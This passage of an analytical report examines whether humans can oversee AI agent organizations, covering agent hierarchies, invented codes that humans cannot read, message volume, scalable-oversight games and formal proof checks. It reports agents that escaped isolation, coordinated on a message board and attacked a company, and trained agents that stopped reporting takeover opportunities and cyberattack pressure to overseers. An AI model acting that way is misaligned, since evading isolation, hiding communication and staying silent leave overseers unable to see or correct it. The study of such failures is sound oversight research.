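The clearest benefit was speed. A single agent that wrote as many tokens as the eight-specialist organization scored about as well, but took three times as long. An overseer therefore receives work of similar quality sooner, with nine traces instead of one.

### Lead agents

At the start of training, specialists usually reported directly to the chief agent, but over time the chief agent began to hire leads. In 15 software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. Specialists read the lead's trace 15 times as often as they read another specialist's. The chief agent also relied on the lead, and looked at the other specialists 89 percent less than in teams without a lead.

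The theories of Radner and of Bolton and Dewatripont both predict hierarchies when processing information is costly, and the lead agent does act as a hub. But it takes twice as many actions that directly build the software as other specialists do, and only 6.5 percent of its actions go to coordination, compared with 31 percent for the rest, so it isn't mainly a manager who summarizes others' work. Zarov and colleagues compare it to a surgeon supported by a team.

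Hierarchies can also form without such training. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as summarized by Zarov and colleagues, a team of 100 agents with only messaging tools settled into two tiers on a formal-proof task, with about a dozen agents acting as sub-leads. On a different task, the same model's team stayed flat. It is hard to tell how much of this is a response to communication costs and how much is imitation of human companies, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about them. In Avalon-M1, the researchers also imposed the chief agent from the beginning.

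The structure affects what an overseer can learn from the agent she deals with. In the larger teams, the share of time specialists spent coordinating with each other rose from 4.7 to about 11.7 percent during training. In teams of every size, they spent only 0.9 to 3.1 percent on the chief agent. Suppose the warehouse manager asks the chief agent why the plan groups the brewery with the hospitals. One specialist may have found the pattern, discussed it with another and passed it to a lead, so the chief agent may know only the lead's version. The chief agent has formal authority within the team, but the lead probably has much of the real authority.

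### Do the agents develop a language of their own?

The agents' private reasoning became more clipped during training, though not steadily. Zarov and colleagues measured this by how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared, and they suspect that the deadline encouraged the agents to save words. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning lets a model's language drift, but dropping articles is a very mild form of drift.

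The messages the researchers quote are in ordinary English. One lead engineer reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing, sorted the failures into three groups and named the teammates responsible for each. A programmer could follow this without learning anything new. The researchers chose these examples, so typical messages may be less clear.

Stronger pressure can produce a code that people can't follow. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated an imaginary alien. Only one agent could see the symptoms, and only the other knew the treatments. Each character they sent used up one second. The agents stayed in English when they had 2,000 seconds per round, but invented compact languages when they had 150 seconds and could discuss their conventions freely between rounds.

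The researchers measured how poorly a model of English predicted the messages. The average score rose from 320 under the easiest conditions to 1,700 under the hardest. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all invented languages consistently. Weaker open models didn't, but they could learn an existing invented language from examples of its use. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the languages incomprehensible to humans, though the score measures only how unlike English the messages are. A person who studied enough examples might learn them too. An overseer could also read the discussions between rounds, where the agents agreed on what their terms meant.

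In this experiment, the agents needed both a severe limit on length and a place to agree on conventions. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), other agents needed an explicit instruction from the researchers to develop efficient variants of language that outsiders found hard to interpret. A company that doesn't penalize its agents for every character may therefore see little of such language. Still, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that communication doesn't automatically stay readable when developers train agents for joint performance, and cites earlier experiments in which such agents drifted away from human language.

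Agents may stop exchanging text at all, which is a bigger threat to readability. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes systems in which agents pass each other internal caches, the stored numbers that a model computes while processing a text. This method lets them transmit far more information, but a third party can no longer read the exchange. It is also close to the complete transfer of working state that Imas and colleagues describe. If this kind of transfer allows AI organizations to grow, it would also leave their overseers with no messages to read.

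### How long would it take to read everything?

Readable messages don't help an overseer much if there are too many to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up a message board during a security test, and many of them later attacked the company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13.

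If the items averaged 50 words each, a person reading 200 words a minute would need 292 hours to read them all, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. At 20 words per item she would need 117 hours, and at 200 words she would need 1,167. These averages are guesses, and the files could be much longer than the messages. The estimates also leave out time spent working out what a message means or looking up the one it answers.

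The agents posted nearly ten items a minute on average. At 50 words each, keeping up would take about seven people reading eight hours a day for five days. A large company could afford that many readers for one serious incident, but not for every team of agents it runs.

Besides the message board, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which they describe as extremely long. If those averaged 50,000 words, reading them would take one person another 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

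The imbalance arises because agents write much faster than people read. To compare how long different arrangements take, Zarov and colleagues assume that an agent writes 50 tokens a second and reads 15,000. At three quarters of a word per token, one agent writes 2,250 words a minute, about 11 times as fast as the manager reads. Keeping up with nine agents writing without a break would take about 100 human readers. Another agent could easily read all nine traces, so the team has little reason to write less for the sake of other agents.

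### Agents that don't report problems

An overseer who can't read everything needs the agents to tell her when something is wrong. Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents would do this in three scenarios at different points in training, with 30 runs each time. In one scenario, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report.

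| Scenario and what the researchers counted | After 50 steps of training | Lowest point | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control: runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluations team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Doctored safety report: engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

Reporting fell early and stayed low in the first two scenarios. In the third, it fell and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance. The agents almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves. None took control or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99 percent of the engineers refused to sign. Their reasoning usually showed that they recognized the problem, although by the end at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in only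 70 percent of the cyberattack runs.

The agents had the relevant concept, could put it in English and had someone to tell, but mostly reported nothing to the humans, so translation wasn't the obstacle. This also differs from the case of Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, who does report, but vaguely, to influence a decision.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the decline may have occurred because training never rewarded the agents for telling outsiders anything. Over the same period, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 percent, so communication grew where it could contribute to the reward. But their experiments don't isolate the cause. They didn't train a comparable single agent on the same tasks, so the decline might come from reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with the shared reward. They also tested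 only one fairly small model.

### Volume, silence or an alien code?

The volume of messages is probably the tightest limit on human overseers of AI organizations at present. It limits them even when every message is in plain English and every agent is honest, and the problem grows as companies run more agents. Unfamiliar language appears mainly under conditions that a company can avoid, such as charging agents for every character or letting them exchange caches. It could quickly become more common if those methods turn out to be much more efficient. Plain messages can also hide unfamiliar concepts, as with the customer grouping, but an overseer faces that problem only after she has found the relevant message.

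The manager can read less by sampling. Reading a random 1 percent of 70,000 items would take her about three hours. If 500 of the 70,000 mentioned a problem, she would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only ten did, her chance would be about 10 percent. Sampling can therefore show her what is common across the organization, but it would probably miss a single exchange in which two specialists decided to ignore a safety rule.

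She can also rely on summaries. In Avalon-M1, leads took in about five times as much text from their teammates as they passed up to the chief agent. If two levels of agents each reduced the text by that much, her 292 hours of reading would shrink to about 12. But she would then see only what the agents chose to pass on, so a decline in reporting would be much more serious than if she could read the originals. A company that relies on summaries should reward its agents for reporting problems to people, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try. It would also have to check some of the originals, because agents rewarded for reports may learn to send too many.

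## Can another AI or a formal check stand in for the overseer's own understanding?

The warehouse manager could have another AI read the plan, or the agents' thousands of messages, and tell her what matters. In Crémer and colleagues' theory, such a translator lets two groups keep their own codes and passes on each message as precisely as the receiver's words allow. But a translator with a long text and a busy reader also has to choose what to pass on, which the theory leaves out.

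Suppose ten considerations bear on the plan, six in favor and four against, and the manager has time to read three. The translator could pick three in favor or three against, and everything she read would be true. This choice largely determines what she does, so the translator gains real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Even without an aim of its own, a model that learned to write summaries people rate highly might drop the awkward considerations because readers like a clear story. The manager can ask for everything that counts against the plan, but she still depends on the translator to recognize it.

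Readers of AI-produced mathematics already depend on such choices. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. Those summaries were abridged, so they may leave out doubts and failed attempts.

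A separate model can read the full text instead, but it may not be capable enough to judge it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, but a person who can't judge the proof herself can't tell whether the proof is flawed or the model failed to understand it.

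### What happens as the gap widens?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had AI models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard". In one game, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question and the Guard decides who is right. The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

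*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ʜ − *E*ɢ)/400)),

where *E*ʜ and *E*ɢ are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

Greater general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard, raised these ratings at different rates. In the code game, it helped Houdinis more than Guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it. In most of the debate tests, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them.

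Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 10.0 percent of the time in the code game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia and 9.4 percent in a simulation of an AI trying to escape from a company. Debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50 percent of the time.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. Whether a chain helps depends on the game. Suppose the gap is 800 points, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. A single check succeeds 9 percent of the time. Four checks across gaps of 200 points each succeed 76 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 33 percent of the time. Without the Guard's advantage, splitting the gap lowers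 the chance of success.

The percentages aren't forecasts for the manager's system, because the models are now old, the researchers told them to misbehave, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Other results are also mixed. Roytburg and colleagues' small readers didn't consistently do worse with stronger models, and even a far weaker verifier was enough in the prover-verifier games.

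### Do AI readers make the same mistakes?

A company could use several AI readers and trust whatever they agree on, but this works only if their mistakes differ. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from a measure that subtracts chance:

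similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match in 91 percent of cases, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study doesn't establish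 what caused these correlations, and it measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert shared errors into a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. Ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one dataset, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. If two readers are each wrong about 8 percent of plans, they should both be wrong about roughly 6 plans in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.56, it is 48.

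Part of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong answer. If 3 percent of the key's answers were wrong and the judges made independent errors 5 percent of the time, their measured correlation would still be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers in the key, but on the ten weaker judges, who make so many errors that a few wrong answers hardly change the correlation.

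Choosing a reader from another company may not help much, though the evidence is mixed. In the same study, top models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Choosing a cheaper or more expensive reader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap specialized judges and general language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

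Combining strong and weak models gave the most independent evidence, because a top model and a small open one had an error correlation of only 0.07. However, the mixed group wasn't always more accurate. On one dataset, a majority of eleven mixed judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three top models. On a second dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0. A weaker model may help the manager more by picking out plans to examine than by voting.

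Using a copy of the system as the translator takes the least effort, because it has already learned the code. A model from another family has to work the code out, as Gemini did with Kimi's compressed text. But a copy has learned from the same data as the original. If the brewery and the hospitals moved together only by coincidence, a copy would probably group them as the original did and explain the grouping fluently.

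Suppose 10 of the manager's 100 plans are bad. An unrelated reader that catches 80 percent of them leaves 2. If a copy of the manager has the same blind spot on 5 of the bad plans and catches 80 percent of the other 5, it leaves 6. The copy is still useful, but the manager would be wrong to treat its approval as an independent check.

OpenAI's release of ten mathematical results in August 2026 shows how much one model can do in both producing and explaining a proof. In the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that a version of Astra had found the arguments, helped people write them up, translated them into a language that a computer can check, and narrated its own thinking. Only the computer check was independent of the model.

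### Checking a result without following the argument

A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean, the checkable language, and a program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add convenient axioms, so readers also need to check for both. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs from August had none of these gaps.

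A proof checker works without information about how anyone found the proof, is unaffected by persuasive style, and shares no training data with the model. Its verdict is what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, or close to it, since rerunning the program takes little effort. Producing the formal proof can also be fairly quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 to formalize and verify the solution. Seven weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

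Only some of the results in OpenAI's October manuscripts had this check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two others, which built on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the ones without Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 lack a Lean proof. Checking them at a week each would take one expert more than four years.

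### What a proof checker leaves open

A Lean proof shows that a statement is true, given the axioms, but not that the accompanying explanation is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which confirms the claim but not the argument they had given it.

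Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and proves a weaker result by a different method. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and according to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So mathematicians can rely on the theorem but can't assume the proof they read in the paper is the one the checker verified. The manager has the same problem when a clear argument for a plan differs from the system's actual reasons.

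The researchers also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing correctly. This is a worst-case result and doesn't rule out translations that are usually faithful. Astra itself pointed out both mismatches, with page and line numbers, in just over three minutes each. The researchers had told it which passages worried them, and they still had to check its answers by hand, which they call highly time-consuming. But readers need to trust an AI translator much less when it identifies exactly where to look.

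Someone must also confirm that the formal statement is the one people wanted. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never gives less than zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a programmer defined a warehouse's spare space as capacity minus stock using these numbers, Lean would accept a proof that spare space is never negative, even for an overfull warehouse. The definition looks right to anyone who doesn't know this convention. *Updates*, by the developer gasstationmanager (2026), recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and checking the proofs against them. People then have far less to read than the full proof, but they have to read the statements carefully.

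Humans also need to judge whether a result is new and important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already published (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). A valid Lean proof of each result wouldn't have revealed that it was already known.

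### Which decisions have such a check?

A formal check works only if someone can state the requirement exactly and the relevant facts are already available. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, but most management decisions meet them only in part.

| Decision | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a theorem | Whether it follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement, and whether it is new or useful |
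| Install software | Whether it meets a written specification | Whether the specification covers everything that matters |
| Empty two warehouses | Whether the other seven can serve all customers under a given forecast | Whether the forecast is believable and the saving is worth the risk |
| Promote an employee | Whether she meets the formal requirements | Nearly everything else |

The manager can still get more from a check than the table suggests if she chooses the requirement well. She could ask for proof that the seven remaining warehouses can serve every customer as long as demand in each region stays within 20 percent of last winter's. She would then have to judge only whether demand might go outside that range, and she knows the regions. She would not need to understand the brewery's connection with the hospitals, because the guarantee would hold whether or not the grouping was real.

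A formal check can stand in for the overseer's own understanding only if she, or someone she trusts, writes the requirement. If the system writes both the requirement and the proof, it chooses what to prove, and it could leave out hospitals' emergency orders, for example, without making a false statement.

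## Do readable explanations give overseers real authority?

A formal check leaves part of the decision to the manager, who relies mostly on the system's explanation for that part. The explanation gives her real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, only if it lets her change decisions that should change, and a company can test whether it does.

### How to test for real authority

Four results together would be good evidence that an overseer has real authority:

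1. She finds errors that somebody has planted in the plans.
2. She rejects bad plans much more often than good ones.
3. She can give grounds for a different decision from the one the system proposed.
4. When she objects, the decision changes.

Her approval rate reveals none of this. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are bad. A manager who rejects ten plans at random and one who rejects eight bad plans and two good ones both approve 90 percent. A more useful measure is

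discrimination = share of bad plans rejected − share of good plans rejected,

which averages 0 for the first manager and is 78 percentage points for the second.

Nobody knows for certain whether most real plans are good or bad, so the company has to plant some errors. It needs a fair number of them, because a manager who catches 10 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Making the errors resemble real ones is harder, because people can plant only mistakes they can think of, such as a wrong capacity figure. If the brewery and the hospitals moved together by coincidence, the mistake involves a concept that nobody at the company has, and a manager who catches every wrong figure could still miss it. Old plans that later turned out badly might provide more realistic errors.

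*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test whether staff at AI developers can give grounds for the work they approve, which increasingly includes code and research produced by AI systems. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and call in the people responsible at short notice, for up to about 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain, without using AI, what the work does, why they chose that design and how it can fail. If nobody could explain an important part, the developer would have to pause every release that depends on it. To have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure, auditors would need 17 random audits if a quarter of all work would fail, and 90 if only 5 percent would.

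The proposal has no track record yet. It also doesn't require staff to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behavior, which is reasonable because often nobody can. But the manager could then pass by describing how the company tested the model and chose its data, without knowing why the model groups the brewery with the hospitals.

An overseer may also have good grounds for objecting but not act on them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation for differences in rank or experience so large that junior people keep their doubts to themselves. A manager who knows the system usually outperforms her might keep quiet for the same reason, or her superiors might overrule her. The company can find out whether this happens by recording every objection and what followed.

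### What explanations do to people's decisions

Most experiments measure whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of the older ones, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects as *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

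The losses came from tasks that the AI did better than people, where adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). On tasks that people did better, combining the two led to a gain (0.46). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

Two experiments with the same design illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI advice 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 81 percent, and people with AI advice 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. The people reading hotel reviews could overrule the AI and did, but on balance this made the decisions less accurate than the AI's alone. So an overseer who often changes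 decisions doesn't necessarily have the kind of authority that justifies employing her.

The experiments in that summary mostly predate the more fluent explanations that modern language models write. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 predictions with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

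People followed the AI's advice more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but none of the explanations made them significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which overseers seldom do. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and didn't clearly increase reliance, so people may have noticed that these explanations were exaggerated.

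*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, was about 10 points without explanations and 12 with them, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. An overseer with discrimination this low would let most bad plans through or block many good ones.

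### When do explanations help?

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports similar experiments on two kinds of problem. The first was visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. They were right 37 percent of the time alone, 50 percent with the AI's answer and 49 percent with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy.

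The second kind was logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people, 20 for each kind of support, answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Replaced wrong advice with the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
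| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the AI's explanations helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Discrimination was at least 37 points, and people with explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60 percent of the time, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The groups were small. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong advice, so at least one of these is probably a misprint, although the averages are consistent with each other.

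The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. She can compare each step with the text and see where it goes wrong. With a visual puzzle, she has to turn a description of shapes back into a pattern, which may be about as hard as solving the puzzle herself. By this reasoning, an explanation should help the warehouse manager check whether transport costs add up, but not whether the brewery belongs with the hospitals, because she doesn't have the evidence for that.

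Giving an overseer the evidence might help, if she looks at it. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier studies found that links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people in such studies opened the sources. *Is That Clear?* also reports that people relied less on bad advice when checking was more worthwhile, and that steps that made people deliberate worked, but people liked them less. Companies that choose explanations by staff satisfaction could therefore easily end up with the less effective kind.

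### What happens when people have too much to review?

People in these experiments made a few dozen decisions at most. Software companies provide evidence about people who have to review far more. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the program. The reviewer is a small-scale overseer because she can approve the change, ask for corrections or reject it.

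*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI tools had written about 90 percent of the changes, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

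The usual signs of quality hardly moved. The share of changes that the company accepted slipped from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But the company was making 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Together, the growth in volume and the reported shares imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 changes the company used to make.

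| Type of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

One reading is that review remained effective. People wrote comments on about two thirds more changes than before, and automated reviewers went from covering 19 percent of changes to covering 84 percent. AI-written changes got about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and they took longer to get through review. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the extra changes needed less human attention, and reviewers spent their time on the changes that mattered.

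The other reading is that review became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if she had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without it. The quality figures are weak evidence against this reading, because people revert only the faults they notice, and a team that reads less may notice fewer. The figures would also miss faults that cause trouble only years later. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

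Human review clearly seems to have got thinner, but the data can't show whether it got less effective. The company could find out by planting faults and counting how many its reviewers catch as their workload changes. It could also assign changes at random to a careful human review or to the usual process, then compare how many cause serious problems. If careful review lowered the rate of serious problems from 2 to 1 percent, about 2,300 changes in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. 105 developers making 44 changes a month each would produce enough for both groups in a month.

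Other evidence on software is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from organizations that develop AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI help were closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI coding agents received more comments on average than changes written by people. These results are compatible if AI-written changes are longer, because a longer change can get more comments in total but fewer per line.

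Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs. If overseers lose skill in the same way, a manager who catches planted errors in her first year might miss them in her third, so the company should repeat the test.

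### What does the EU AI Act ask of an overseer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or dismiss staff. The winter plan alone would probably not fall under it, but a system that also decided which warehouse workers to dismiss probably would. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

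Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let the overseer do several things, in proportion to the risks, and the manager could do most of them without understanding the system's reasons.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Without following the system's reasons |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limitations | Largely possible, from test results and its record |
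| Detect malfunctions and unexpected behavior | Possible if they show in the plans or their results |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Possible, though it may not change what she does |
| Interpret its output correctly | Possible only if its words mean what she thinks they mean |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Possible, but she may not know when she should |
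| Stop it | Possible |

An overseer could probably meet the literal requirements of Article 14 even if she could not follow the system's reasons. The article requires her to understand the system, not each decision, and as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It also concerns what she is able to do, so a company could comply even if she approved everything.

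The weakest point in this argument is interpretation. If the system uses "typical retail customers" to refer to different customers than she assumes, she misinterprets the output even though she can read every word. A regulator could also read the requirement that oversight be effective more strictly, and ask for evidence that overseers catch a minimum share of planted errors at their normal workload. That would be much harder to satisfy with an override button and a training course.

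### Does it matter outside the company?

A company whose managers no longer understand its plans may still make good profits, but *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) gives a reason why the rest of society might lose. In its theory, people learn what their jobs require and use the same knowledge to judge politicians. A customs specialist can assess a new inspection rule, but to assess a port expansion she would also need to know how inspections, berths and inland transport fit together, which coordinators have to know for their jobs.

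The theory limits a person's understanding of an issue by the field in which she knows least relative to what the issue requires, and reduces it further if the issue combines several fields. In one of Bonomi's examples, there are three equally important fields and 16 percent of workers coordinate all three. On an issue that needs all three fields, each coordinator scores ½ and everyone else scores 0, so average understanding *B* is 0.08. Two competing politicians then choose how much effort *e* to put into good policy, and in equilibrium

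*e c*′(*e*) = *B*/4,

where *c*′(*e*) is the cost of a little more effort. If the total cost is *e*²/2, effort equals √*B*/2. Suppose AI took over half of the coordinating jobs and those people became specialists. Average understanding would fall to 0.04 and political effort by 29 percent.

Automating the specialists' work would have the opposite effect, because more of the remaining jobs would involve coordination. But companies have no reason to consider voters' understanding. Bonomi finds that even a small gain in productivity can lead them to automate coordination when automating specialist work would be better for society. The same reasoning applies to the manager, whose week of study might not improve the winter plans enough to cover its cost. The company would ignore any improvement in her judgment as a citizen.

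The evidence behind the theory is modest. In a European Central Bank survey, each of two coordinating duties was associated with a 2.6 percentage point higher share of correct answers about inflation and the bank's role. The difference was 1.3 points when the same person was compared across years. Neither figure shows that the duties caused the difference, and the data don't test whether better-informed voters get more effort from politicians. The argument is a good reason not to measure oversight only by a company's results, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

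### People already govern experts they don't understand

One reply is that human authority has never required this much understanding. Boards approve engineers' plans, ministers base decisions on epidemiologists' advice, and patients consent to operations they couldn't describe. If a patient has real authority over her surgeon, the manager could presumably have it over the system.

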